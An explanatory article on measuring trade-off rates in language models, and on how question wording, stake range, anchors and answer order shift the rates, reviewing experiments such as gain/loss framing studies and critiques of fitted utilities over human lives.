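# How framing, range and anchoring shift the trade-off rates measured in language models

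## What is a trade-off rate, and how can the question distort it?

A trade-off rate, which some papers call an exchange rate, is the amount of one good that a chooser's decisions imply is worth one unit of another, such as dollars per hour of waiting or lives in one country per life in another. Economists have long inferred such rates from people's choices, and researchers now apply the same methods to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They do this partly for a practical reason. People let these models make decisions about travel, shopping and savings, but their instructions rarely specify how much money they would give up for comfort or safety, so the model's choices imply a rate that the user didn't provide.

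Asking a model directly for its trade-off rate is unreliable, because it may decline to answer or give a number that its own choices contradict. Researchers therefore tend to infer the rate from many small choices. They have to present each choice as text, with a specific wording and specific amounts in a specific order. Sometimes the measured rate changes when only these details change and the goods stay the same. Such a change is an artifact, meaning that it comes from a feature of the question that should not matter to the value being studied.

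### Finding the point where the choice flips

The simplest method is a forced choice with graded stakes. Suppose a model must decide whether a traveller should accept an hour's wait in return for x dollars, and may answer only yes or no. The researcher asks the question at $5, $10, $20, $40 and $80, a set of amounts called the grid. At $5 the model nearly always declines, and at $80 it nearly always accepts. The switch point is the amount in between at which the two answers are equally likely. If that amount is $20, the trade-off rate is $20 per hour.

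Researchers have valued walking and waiting in roughly this way, and Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, varied the intensity of the pain attached to the best-scoring move in a game. Some designs relax the forced choice. *Mind the Gap* (2026), for example, also permits the answers "equal" and "depends", and leaves them out when it ranks the options. Requiring a yes or no gives a cleaner curve but records real indifference as one answer or the other.

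One answer per amount is not enough, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Before each piece of text, or token, the model computes a score for every token it could produce next. These scores are called logits. The software converts them into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws scatter. Keeling and colleagues accordingly ran each version of their game 50 times. The share of yes answers at each amount estimates the probability P of accepting, and the researcher fits a logistic curve to those shares:

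P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1 ln x)))

Here b0 sets the overall leaning and b1 sets the slope, or how sharply the answer responds to the stake. The natural logarithm, ln x, makes a step from $10 to $20 count as much as a step from $20 to $40, which suits goods like money and lives, whose amounts span several orders of magnitude. P equals one half when b0 + b1 ln x = 0, so the switch point is exp(−b0/b1), or −b0/b1 when the stake is entered directly, as in the pain game. With the logarithm, the odds of accepting equal the ratio of the stake to the switch point, raised to the power b1. If the switch point is $20 and the slope is 2, an offer of $40 has odds of 4 to 1, or 80% acceptance, and an offer of $10 has 20% acceptance.

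The curve comes from psychophysics, the study of how judgments depend on physical stimuli. Work in that field, such as *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026), describes the curve by a threshold and a sensitivity. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) uses the traditional name for the 50% point, the "point of subjective equality". Psychophysicists often add lapse terms, which give the curve a floor and a ceiling to account for answers that don't depend on the stimulus. These terms matter for language models too. If a model refuses one offer in five whatever the stake, its acceptance rate levels off at 80%. With a slope of 2, the raw 50% crossing then moves from $20 to almost $26, although the answers that depend on the stake have not changed.

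The logistic form has firmer support for language models than for people. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove that the sampling rule is identical to a standard economic model of choice, in which each option has a fixed utility plus a random disturbance and the option with the higher total is chosen. When the answer is a single token, the log-odds between two answers equal the difference between their logits divided by the temperature. It is still an assumption that this difference is linear in ln x. The proof also covers only single-token answers, and a model that writes out its reasoning first makes many random draws before it answers.

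Temperature divides b0 and b1 by the same number, so it cancels out of exp(−b0/b1). Changing the temperature therefore doesn't move the switch point, but it changes the choice shares at every other stake.

The method can also fail to yield a rate. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly a model's willingness to act rises with the net number of lives saved. A slope near zero there means the stakes hardly affect the decision, and dividing by it produces an enormous or meaningless switch point. If the choice instead flips completely between two neighbouring amounts, the switch point lies somewhere between them, but the data can't locate it more precisely.

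Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, encountered a more extreme case of this. They had models choose between hotel rooms in 240 pairs, with the rooms differing in price, view, floor and several other features. In such a design, each feature's rate is its coefficient in the fitted choice model divided by the price coefficient, with the sign reversed. The estimated rate for hotel club access was HK$1,874 for Llama 3.3 70B, HK$1,349 for GPT-4o and HK$849 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with HK$437 in an earlier survey of human guests. But when the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. No finite set of coefficients fits such answers best, so the answers yielded no rate for any feature.

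### Getting a rate from fitted utilities

A separate grid for every pair of goods becomes expensive once there are dozens of goods. The alternative is to give every outcome a utility, a number that stands for how strongly the choices favour it, and to work out the rates afterwards. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, show a model two outcomes, ask which it would prefer, accept only "A" or "B", and repeat the question with the order swapped. They treat the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², which gives

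P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A computer then finds the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

To get from utilities to a rate, the outcomes have to come in amounts: 10 lives saved in country X, 100 lives saved in country Y, and so on. For each good the researcher fits a curve through the utilities of its different amounts,

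u = a + b ln N

where N is the number of units, a is the utility of a single unit (since ln 1 = 0) and b is the speed at which utility grows with the amount. Two amounts trade evenly when their utilities are equal. If both goods have the same slope b, then aX + b ln NX = aY + b ln NY, and rearranging gives

NY / NX = exp((aX − aY) / b)

The trade-off rate is the number of units of Y that match one unit of X. A utility gap of 1 with a slope of 0.5 gives a rate of about 7.4, and halving the slope to 0.25 raises the rate to about 55. Because the formula exponentiates the ratio of the utility gap to the slope, a modest difference in utility can produce a very large rate when utility barely grows with the amount.

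When the slopes differ, the rate depends on the amount. If the gap is still 1 but X has a slope of 0.6 and Y a slope of 0.5, one unit of X matches 7.4 units of Y, but 100 units of X match about 1,860 units of Y, or 18.6 per unit of X. Anyone reporting a rate from such curves has to state the amount at which it holds.

The two routes share a structure. If the log-odds of choosing X over Y are proportional to the difference in utility, then the gap aX − aY corresponds to b0 and the common slope b to b1, although the normal and logistic curves differ a little in shape. The data support a switch point more directly, because it lies among choices that the model actually made. A rate from fitted utilities may describe an exchange that no prompt offered, and it depends on the logarithmic curve being right at the amounts in question.

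*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven recent models over religions, animals, countries and policies, and the fitted values correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. This is strong evidence that a single ranking summarises a model's answers to one kind of question. It does not show that a reworded question would produce the same ranking, let alone the same trade-off rates.

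### Which changes should leave the rate alone?

In decision theory, equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice, which economists call description invariance. Similarly, equivalent procedures for eliciting a value should lead to the same value, which they call procedure invariance. A trade-off rate should satisfy both principles if it is a property of the model alone, rather than of the model and a particular questionnaire together.

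Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested the second principle on six models. They gave each model a short description of a user's tastes and asked for dollar amounts in two ways. In one, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item. In the other, they showed two priced offers and asked how far the second price would have to move to make the user indifferent between them. If a user would pay $300 for one flight and $340 for another, and both cost $250, the price of the second should have to rise by $40 to make the user indifferent. Depending on the model, the two methods disagreed by more than sampling error in 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2.1% to 12.5%. Even the best-fitting single set of values missed the models' average answers by 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments,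 and by 18.9% to 44.9% for hotel rooms. These are stated prices, which Ford and colleagues did not compare with choices. But they bear directly on how much of one good a model treats as worth another, and they show that the form of the question can change the figure even for ordinary goods.

Buchanan and Foster found less severe inconsistency in choices between investment portfolios. All twelve models they tested favoured a portfolio that was better on both return and risk, and their rankings were rarely circular. The strength of their preferences was much less stable. Adding a third portfolio, worse than both of the others, changed the odds between the original two. This complicates measuring trade-off rates, which depend on the strength of preference.

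Three features of a question have attracted particular suspicion.

A frame is one of several wordings of the same outcomes, such as people saved or people who die. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) contains an unusually clean example, in which the prompt describes a population with two groups and gives either each group's success rate or the matching failure rates. Both versions ask for the overall chance of success, so the correct answer is the same and any difference between the replies is due to the frame. Replies to questions about values can be compared across frames in the same way, even though those questions have no correct answer.

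In practice, rewording a question often changes the facts in it too. In the hotel study, Reusens and colleagues cut the clause explaining that club access included breakfast and evening cocktails, and Llama's rate for the club fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. They take this as a sign that features with longer descriptions weigh more in the choice. That may be so, but the shorter prompt also leaves out what the club provides, and access is arguably worth less if it isn't known to include breakfast. Only a rewording that keeps all the facts can isolate the effect of the wording.

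A range effect is a change in the switch point caused by the lowest and highest stakes on offer. The switch point for an hour's wait might be $15 when the offers run from $1 to $30, and $40 when they run from $10 to $200. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) gives a reason to expect a similar effect in models, though its data are ratings rather than trade-off rates. Models rated a feeling about stock-price movements of different sizes. When each movement was shown alone, further increases in size changed the ratings less and less. When other outcomes or earlier ratings were in view, the relationship between size and rating was closer to linear.

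The rest of the grid can affect the model's answer to a question only if the model can see it. It can under joint presentation, where one prompt shows all the questions together, but not under separate presentation, where each question opens a fresh conversation. The grid can still distort the result under separate presentation, but through the curve fitting rather than the model's answers. For example, a curve fitted to offers between $1 and $10 has to extrapolate to reach a switch point at $20.

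An anchor is a value shown before the answer that may pull the answer towards it. A prompt might mention that another passenger received $200 for waiting, or include a worked example with a large sum. What others were paid is reasonable evidence of a going price, so the clearest tests use a number with no bearing on the question.

### From a gap in choices to a shift in the rate

The natural measure of an artifact is the shift factor, which is the rate under one version of a question divided by the rate under another. A value of 1 means no shift. For the hotel club, the rate is 864 under the short description and 1,874 under the long one, so the shift factor is 0.46.

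Ratios of this kind belong on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 2 and a factor of 0.5 are equally large shifts in opposite directions, yet their ordinary average is 1.25, which looks like an overall upward shift. Their logarithms, 0.69 and −0.69, average to zero. Using logarithms also makes the arbitrary choice between dollars per hour and hours per dollar unimportant, because switching between them changes only the sign.

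Many experiments on wording report no rate at all. They report that a model accepted some offer 50% of the time in one version and 20% in the other. To convert such a gap, suppose that the rewording adds a constant d to the log-odds at every stake and leaves the slope unchanged. The new switch point is where b0 + d + b1 ln x = 0, which gives

new switch point = exp(−(b0 + d)/b1) = old switch point × exp(−d/b1)

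The shift factor is therefore exp(−d/b1). At the old switch point the odds were even, so their logarithm was 0. A fall to 20% acceptance means odds of 1 to 4, so d = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The effect on the rate depends on the slope. The three curves below start from the same $20 per hour.

| Slope b1 | Acceptance at $40 before the rewording | Shift factor | New switch point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 1.15 | $23 |
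| 2 | 80% | 2 | $40 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 16 | $320 |

The same 30-percentage-point drop in acceptance raises the trade-off rate by 15% for a model that responds sharply to money, and sixteenfold for one that barely responds. In the middle row, the rewording reduces acceptance at $20 to 20%, which was the acceptance at $10 under the old wording, so the offer has to double to make up for the change. On a flat curve, it takes far more money to recover the same log-odds.

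A gap in percentage points therefore does not by itself give the size of a rate artifact, because it also depends on where along the curve the experimenter measured. The same d that cuts acceptance from 50% to 20% cuts it from 95% only to 83%. The gap also depends on temperature. Halving the temperature doubles both d and b1, so acceptance at the old switch point falls from 50% to 6% instead of 20%, but the shift factor stays the same. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports a 0.363 gap in risk between loss and gain wordings, which is good evidence that wording matters but cannot be converted into lives or dollars without a slope. If the rewording also changes the slope, no single d describes its effect, and the safe course is to fit a curve to each version and divide one switch point by the other.

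Slopes differ this much in practice. In the pain game, their absolute values ranged from 0.11 to 2.79 per step of pain. Buchanan and Foster estimated a comparable sensitivity for their twelve models, and it varied nearly fortyfold, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B.

In the hotel data, both Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured whichever room the prompt listed first, by 1.98 and 2.42 in log-odds respectively. Gemini's bias is larger on that measure, but Gemini was also about eleven times as sensitive to price. Price enters the fitted model without a logarithm, so dividing each bias by the price sensitivity converts it to money. Being listed first was worth roughly HK$960 for Llama and HK$100 for Gemini.

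Buchanan and Foster's test with the useless third portfolio gives a similar reversal. On their stability scale from 0 to 1, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.920, so Gemma looks far less stable. Those scores correspond to changes in log-odds of about 2.7 for Gemma and 0.16 for Llama. Dividing each change by the model's sensitivity converts it to percentage points of investment return, the unit of the fitted utility, and gives about 1.8 points for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama. These figures are rough because the published scores are averages over many menus. Even so, Gemma had the smaller shift in value, although its choices moved more.

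## Does gain or loss wording change the choice?

The classic evidence that wording alone can reverse people's choices comes from a problem the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. In it, a disease threatens 600 people. One response programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and otherwise saves nobody. A second version describes the same programmes by their deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people die for certain. Under the other, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that everyone does. Both programmes save 200 people on average. People tend to choose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and the gamble when they read about deaths. Many later experiments have replicated the effect, though its size depends on the task's design.

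The trade-off rate in this problem is the number of certain survivors that the chooser values as much as a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The standard version doesn't measure this rate because it only offers 200 certain survivors. It can show that a change in wording shifted the choice, but not how far the rate moved.

### Six models on the disease problem and its relatives

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) ran the most careful test of this problem on language models in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. They wrote four scenarios with the same structure: an outbreak threatening 600 people, a $600,000 reserve fund at risk, a storm approaching 600 units of city equipment, and a wildfire near 600 hectares of forest. In each, a safe option keeps a third for certain, and a gamble keeps everything or nothing. The gamble's chance of success is one in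 three for the outbreak and the storm, and "between 10% and 50%" for the other two. Every scenario has a gain version and a loss version, so the topic can't explain a difference between the wordings. Each model answered 120 times per wording, in fresh conversations with the options in random order.

All six models chose the safe option less often under loss wording than under gain wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. People shift in the same direction. The table shows the share of safe choices when the models had nothing else to read, and the gap between the two wordings when they could first open "information cards" about the options.

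| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |

The figures in the table are choice shares from models that answered directly. Chandramouli and Gernand turned off Gemini's reasoning step and tested no reasoning models. They cite Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), who compared 20 models and found that conversational models were sensitive to gain and loss wording in risky choices but reasoning models were not. The gaps in the table may therefore be larger than they would be if the models reasoned first.

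The no-card gap also changed when Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the scenarios without changing the numbers or switching between gains and losses. It varied by 7 to 50 points across versions, depending on the model. A framing effect estimated from one pair of sentences could therefore be very inaccurate for another pair with the same meaning.

### What happens when the model can read more

Each scenario had seven cards, covering matters such as cost, timing, reliability and the worst case. A model saw the cards' names, picked up to two, three or four to read, and then chose. Every model's gap was smaller with two cards than with none, but allowing more cards did not always shrink it further. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap had fallen from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's had risen again to 66, higher than with no cards, and Qwen3's had risen from 2 to 10. Chandramouli and Gernand had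 decided beforehand to treat a gap as negligible only if its whole confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Just 2 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit met that standard.

Even the reductions are hard to interpret. Models answered in one step without cards and in two steps with them, so some of the initial drop may come from the change of format. The cards also mostly gave reasons against the gamble, such as delays and side effects, and the models usually opened the ones on reliability and the worst case. A model that leaned towards gambling under loss wording then had new reasons to choose the safe option. Some cards also described outcomes as losses and others as gains, so a model could see both wordings.

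Chandramouli and Gernand fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices over all versions of the scenarios. Measured in log-odds, Gemini 2.5 Flash was as sensitive to the wording with four cards as with none. Loss wording lowered its log-odds of a safe choice by 2.1 in both cases, although the gap between the two wordings in the share of safe choices fell from 30 percentage points to 8. That gap shrank because the cards pushed the share of safe choices towards 100% under both wordings, and near 100% the same change in log-odds makes a smaller difference in percentage points.

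For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from the outbreak scenario worded as "400 people will die for certain". With cards available, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 73% of the time under that wording and GPT-4o 66%, while both chose it at least 96.7% of the time in every other case. Without the outbreak scenario, GPT-4.1's gap was at most 1 point and GPT-4o's at most 3. The two outbreak versions also may not describe exactly the same outcome, because "200 people are saved" doesn't state what happens to the other 400.

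Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios to 198 students, who could open up to four cards. When students opened at most one, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. There was no clear difference when they opened more. This looks like the pattern in several of the models, but it is weak evidence that reading more reduces the effect of wording. Every student saw the outbreak and the fund first, worded as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire, worded as losses, so topic, order and wording changed together. Students also chose how much to read, and they read less in the later scenarios, perhaps because they were tired.

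### What such a gap could mean for a rate

This experiment never varied the stakes, so its results give no slope, and calculating a shift factor requires assuming one. Suppose Gemini's choices respond to the logarithm of the number of people the safe option saves. With a slope of 10, its change of −2.1 in log-odds would mean that the safe option has to save about 247 people under loss wording to be as attractive as one that saves 200 under gain wording, a shift factor of 1.23. With a slope of 2, it would have to save about 571, a factor of 2.9.

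The second case is hard to believe because it would mean the model treats 29 certain deaths under one wording like 400 under the other. Gemini's real slope is therefore probably steeper than 2, though this is a guess. A simple test would be to ask both versions with 50, 100, 200, 300 and 400 certain survivors and fit a curve to each.

### In advice, loss wording pushes the other way

People asking a model for advice often describe one course of action and its chance of success, and ask whether to go ahead. They rarely present two options as neatly matched as those in the disease problem. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* covers 240 of these single-option decisions in healthcare, finance, careers and consumer rights. One version of each gives the chance of a good outcome, say 60%, and the other gives the 40% chance of not achieving it. Two people checked every scenario to confirm that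 the versions differed in nothing else. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of 6,644 complete sets of responses. Only 0.63% reversed between "yes" and "no". When the wording changed from gain to loss, 1,301 answers went from "uncertain" to "no" and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". Together these make up 92% of all changes, so loss wording mostly moved answers toward "no". GPT-4o-mini was the least stable model, changing its answer in 63% of cases. Qwen3-VL-235B was the most stable, but it still changed its answer in 22% of cases even though it wrote out its reasoning. The insensitivity to wording that Ge and colleagues found in reasoning models therefore does not seem to carry over fully to advice.

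Some of these changes would have happened even with identical prompts. In a smaller test with three models and 32 scenarios, answers disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons when the wording was the same and in 34.3% when the wordings were opposite, so most of the instability comes from the wording.

Loss wording made the models more cautious in the advice prompts, but it made them gamble in the disease problem. Psychologists distinguish between the two situations. In the disease problem, the wording changes for both options, and a certain loss looks especially bad. In the advice prompts, the wording changes for only one option, which looks worse when the text mentions failure. Because loss wording can shift choices in either direction, the correction to a measured rate depends on which parts of the question the wording changes.

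The outcome is again a choice share, specifically the share of categories that changed. Since the scenarios used success chances of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, one could in principle find the chance at which a model starts to say yes under each wording. The ratio of those two chances would be a shift factor. A single constant might not describe the shift well, though, because loss wording raised the models' risk ratings (on a scale from 1 to 5) by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when it was 80%.

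### Two prompts for the same vote

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) covers the most models, with 82 from 11 families each given a life-or-death vote 20 times per prompt. Everyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B survive only if enough others also choose B. One prompt begins with the individual's position: choose A and you will survive, but choose B and you will die if fewer than 50% of people choose it. The other describes the group: if more than 50% choose A, those who chose B will die, and if more than 50% choose B, everyone will survive. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the individual prompt and 68.8% with the group prompt.

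Wang and Zhang describe the prompts as logically equivalent, and they nearly are. The rules differ only if the vote splits exactly in half, a case the group prompt leaves undefined. But the prompts don't state all the same facts. The individual prompt states that choosing A is guaranteed to be safe, while readers of the group prompt have to infer this. Only the group prompt mentions that everyone could survive. The individual prompt also specifies that every living human is voting, while the group prompt doesn't say who is voting.

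The difference may not be an artifact, because a sensible choice in a vote like this depends on what other people will do, and they presumably read the same prompt. If the group prompt makes most people choose B, then choosing B is fairly safe and helps protect the others. If the individual prompt makes almost everyone choose A, choosing B is close to suicide. A chooser with stable values could therefore answer the two prompts differently. The result is strong evidence that wording affects models' choices, but weaker evidence that it distorts measurements of their values.

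The gap is also large partly because Wang and Zhang used a low temperature of 0.1. A prompt change that moves the share of single-token B answers from 45% to 55% at a temperature of 1 would move it from 12% to 88% at 0.1. The model families still differed widely. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went from 25% to 35%, an increase that could be due to chance.

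Wang and Zhang also compared responses with and without visible reasoning. The share of B answers rose from 5.4% to 81.1% between the prompts without visible reasoning, and from 0.3% to 25.4% with it. The second rise is much smaller in percentage points, but the two are similar in log-odds, at about 4.3 and 4.7. B answers were less common with visible reasoning under both prompts, and there is no sign that responses with reasoning were less sensitive to the wording. The comparison is rough, since 0.3% is a single answer out of 362 and the responses with reasoning may come from a different mix of models.

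### Buying and selling prices

Buying and selling prices offer a more direct way to study gains and losses, because a buyer gains the object, a seller loses it, and the ratio of the two prices is already a shift factor. People typically demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Barranger, Nair and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting the Endowment Effect under Assigned Ownership*, cite an experiment in which people asked for about twice as much for a mug they owned as they would have paid for it. According to *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (2026), the ratio is especially large for goods that people don't normally trade in markets. Lives and pain are such goods, so a similar effect in language models would be a serious problem for trade-off rates.

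The models tested so far show the opposite pattern, with higher prices for buying an item than for selling it. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked models to price everyday items such as a plain mug, a notebook and a travel umbrella. The model had to state either the minimum price it would accept for an item it had just received or the maximum it would pay for one it didn't own. For Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, the average selling price was $5.17 and the average buying price was $7.89. The ratio of selling to buying price is 0.66, compared with about 2 for the human mug owners. The other models they tested, also mostly small ones with public weights, reversed the human pattern too.

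It isn't clear why. Tak and colleagues suspected that the models read a sale as an attempt to get rid of something unwanted, so they tried two more descriptions. Qwen3-4B's minimum price was $3.84 when the seller wanted to be rid of the item, and $4.13 when the item was an unexpected gift that somebody else asked to buy. Both prices are below the original selling price and far below the buying price. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to quote fair prices instead of bargaining for themselves. A simpler possibility is that the model starts from a normal shop price, then answers below it when asked for a minimum and above it when asked for a maximum. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

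Loss aversion doesn't explain the gap either. People who weigh losses more heavily than gains should set higher selling prices and lower buying prices. In a separate test with coin-flip bets, Qwen3 accepted a possible loss of a dollar when the possible gain was also about a dollar, so it weighed the two about equally. Equal weighting would predict no price gap, not the reversed gap that was observed.

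*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) had earlier tested the endowment effect using an 11-point percentage scale instead of dollar prices. That test can detect a difference between buying and selling, but it doesn't give a ratio to compare with the one from Tak and colleagues.

Reusens and colleagues also measured rates directly in their hotel study, but they varied how flattering the description was. They added two sentences to the description of the harbour view, about the boats of famous people and the most beautiful sunsets over the water. The amount Gemini 3.1 Pro would pay for the view nearly doubled, and the amounts for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B more than quadrupled. As with the club access, the extra text adds facts, so a higher price isn't necessarily a mistake.

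The baseline for the two more sensitive models also depended on which room came first. Swapping the order changed GPT-4o's price for the view from HK$116 to HK$365, and Llama's from HK$511 to HK$193. Reusens and colleagues averaged over both orders, which helps, but a fourfold increase is less striking when room order alone can change the baseline about threefold. Gemini's price hardly changed with the order, at HK$264 and HK$241, so its near-doubling is more convincing.

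### Yes, no and doing nothing

A forced choice is often a yes-or-no question, and how that question is phrased introduces another kind of wording effect. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on moral dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes 22 dilemmas, a representative sample of 285 Americans, and the models GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. In a further study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when the question was rephrased so that "no" meant the opposite action. The human participants did not show this tendency. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* adds that the biases appeared across different ways of prompting the models.

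These are choice shares as well, but a leaning towards "no" would also shift a trade-off rate. Suppose a model's true switch point for an hour's wait is $20, its slope is 2, and its leaning adds 1 to the log-odds of answering "no". Its measured switch point would be $33 if the question is whether the traveller should accept the offer and $12 if the question is whether the traveller should refuse, a shift factor of 2.7. The leaning moves the two estimates in opposite directions by the same ratio, so their geometric mean is the true $20.

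Cheung and colleagues found a second tendency, which this kind of averaging would not remove. In moral dilemmas, the models usually preferred doing nothing to taking action, and this preference was stronger than in people. Psychologists call this omission bias. Ethicists disagree about whether it is a bias, since many people believe that causing a death is worse than allowing one. If a model holds something like that view, a dilemma in which saving five people requires an action that kills one measures both how the model compares the lives and how reluctant it is to intervene. The resulting rate would misstate how the model values lives, even if its answers were entirely consistent. To measure only the comparison of lives, a researcher has to make both options actions or both omissions.

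### Are the models only repeating published findings?

Tversky and Kahneman's problem appears in many textbooks, and a model trained on them might reproduce the human answer. A framing gap would then be better evidence of what the training data contained than of how the model handles other questions.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily models copy published biases. They offered GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B a series of coin-flip bets with a gain of $6 and a loss of between $2 and $10. The loss at which a model stops accepting gives its rate of loss aversion, which is how many dollars of possible gain it requires per dollar of possible loss. In some runs, they first gave the model the abstract of a scientific review of loss aversion in people and told it to answer using only that information.

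The models' rates moved with the human average reported in the review abstract they were shown. GPT-4o's rate was 1.79 after an abstract reporting an average of 1.96, and 1.04 after one reporting 1.07, a shift factor of 1.7. Qwen's rate moved much less, from 1.05 to 1.17. In another experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih described an invented study in which people were either averse to losses or drawn to gains. This time Qwen's rate shifted more than GPT-4o's, with values of 1.74 after the loss-averse version and 0.94 after the gain-seeking one. The size of the invented study, 10,583 participants or 43, made almost no difference.

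So models readily copy a bias that the prompt describes. GPT-4o's rate with no abstract in the prompt, 1.09, is better evidence of whether they recall one from training. That rate may reflect no loss aversion at all, although Yechiam and Tarabeih interpret it as slight aversion. They averaged two ratios, $6 divided by the largest loss the model accepted and $6 divided by the smallest loss it refused. A model that takes every bet with a positive average payoff and declines the even bet of $6 against $6 scores 1.10. GPT-4o's training data must have included a great deal about loss aversion, yet without a reminder it behaved almost exactly like a model with no loss aversion.

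Several other results also count against the idea that models simply repeat what they have read. A model repeating the literature on the endowment effect would set selling prices above buying prices, but the models in *Sparks of Rationality* set them below. Models also leaned towards "no" in moral dilemmas, which they could not have copied from the human participants, who showed no such leaning. When the six models in the information-card study were given no cards, they had large gaps between gain and loss wording in scenarios about equipment and forests as well as in the famous disease scenario, although all four scenarios share the same structure and numbers.

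Repetition of familiar text is still a plausible explanation for part of the evidence. Once GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had cards to read, the wording affected their choices almost only in the outbreak scenario that mentions 400 deaths, the one closest to the textbook version. Chandramouli and Gernand point out that the models may be responding to a familiar passage or to the explicit mention of people dying, but did not test which. A new scenario about deaths, with unfamiliar numbers and a different structure, would help tell the two apart.

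## Do trade-off rates between lives survive rewording?

The best-known trade-off rates measured in a language model concern human lives. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Most of the experiments on gain and loss wording recorded only choice shares, but this one measured rates, so repeating it with another wording shows directly by what factor the rates shift. An independent critic did this with the published code, and most of the difference between the groups disappeared.

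### Where the ten-to-one figures come from

Mazeika and colleagues gave the model two options, worded as observations about the world, and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" One option might be that 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness, and the other that 500 Muslims are. They presented each pair 20 times, ten times in each order.

Averaging over both orders of the options makes sense because a model that answers "A" in both orders seems to value the two options about equally. GPT-4o did this when it had to choose between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Averaging turns the constant "A" into a 50:50 choice. Across many models, utilities fitted to these averages predicted held-out choices better than utilities fitted without averaging.

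Since 500 outcomes form almost 125,000 pairs, the software uses only some of them. It starts with a random selection and fits provisional utilities, then mostly picks pairs whose utilities are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons. In the main experiment, about 9,000 pairs were enough for 500 outcomes.

The rates come from the logarithmic curves described earlier, one fitted to each group's utilities. Mazeika and colleagues drop any group whose curve has a mean squared error above 0.05.

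The software estimates the utility of each amount separately, so a larger amount can receive a lower utility than a smaller one. The critic found that the fitted utility of $600,000 was sometimes higher than that of $800,000, although models usually prefer the larger amount when asked directly. Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, considers this ordinary noise, and fitting a curve through several amounts should average out much of it.

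A single set of utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out preferences in the main experiment, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that picked "A" or "B" at random. This is good evidence that GPT-4o ranks outcomes consistently under this prompt.

### The paper's own robustness checks

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities depend on the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors and odd capitalisation, changed the labels "A" and "B", and rephrased the question. They also placed the questions after long stretches of unrelated programming work. The utilities from the different prompts correlated strongly for both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

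The old and new utilities can correlate strongly even when the rates change a lot. Suppose the utilities of all outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and each group's curve has a slope of 0.25. A shift of only 0.32 in one curve relative to the other then changes a rate from 6.2 to 1.7. If every outcome's utility moved randomly by about that much, the old and new utilities would still correlate at 0.95. A correlation across very different outcomes mostly reflects large gaps in utility, such as the one between a nuclear war and a coffee mug, while the rates between lives depend on much smaller gaps.

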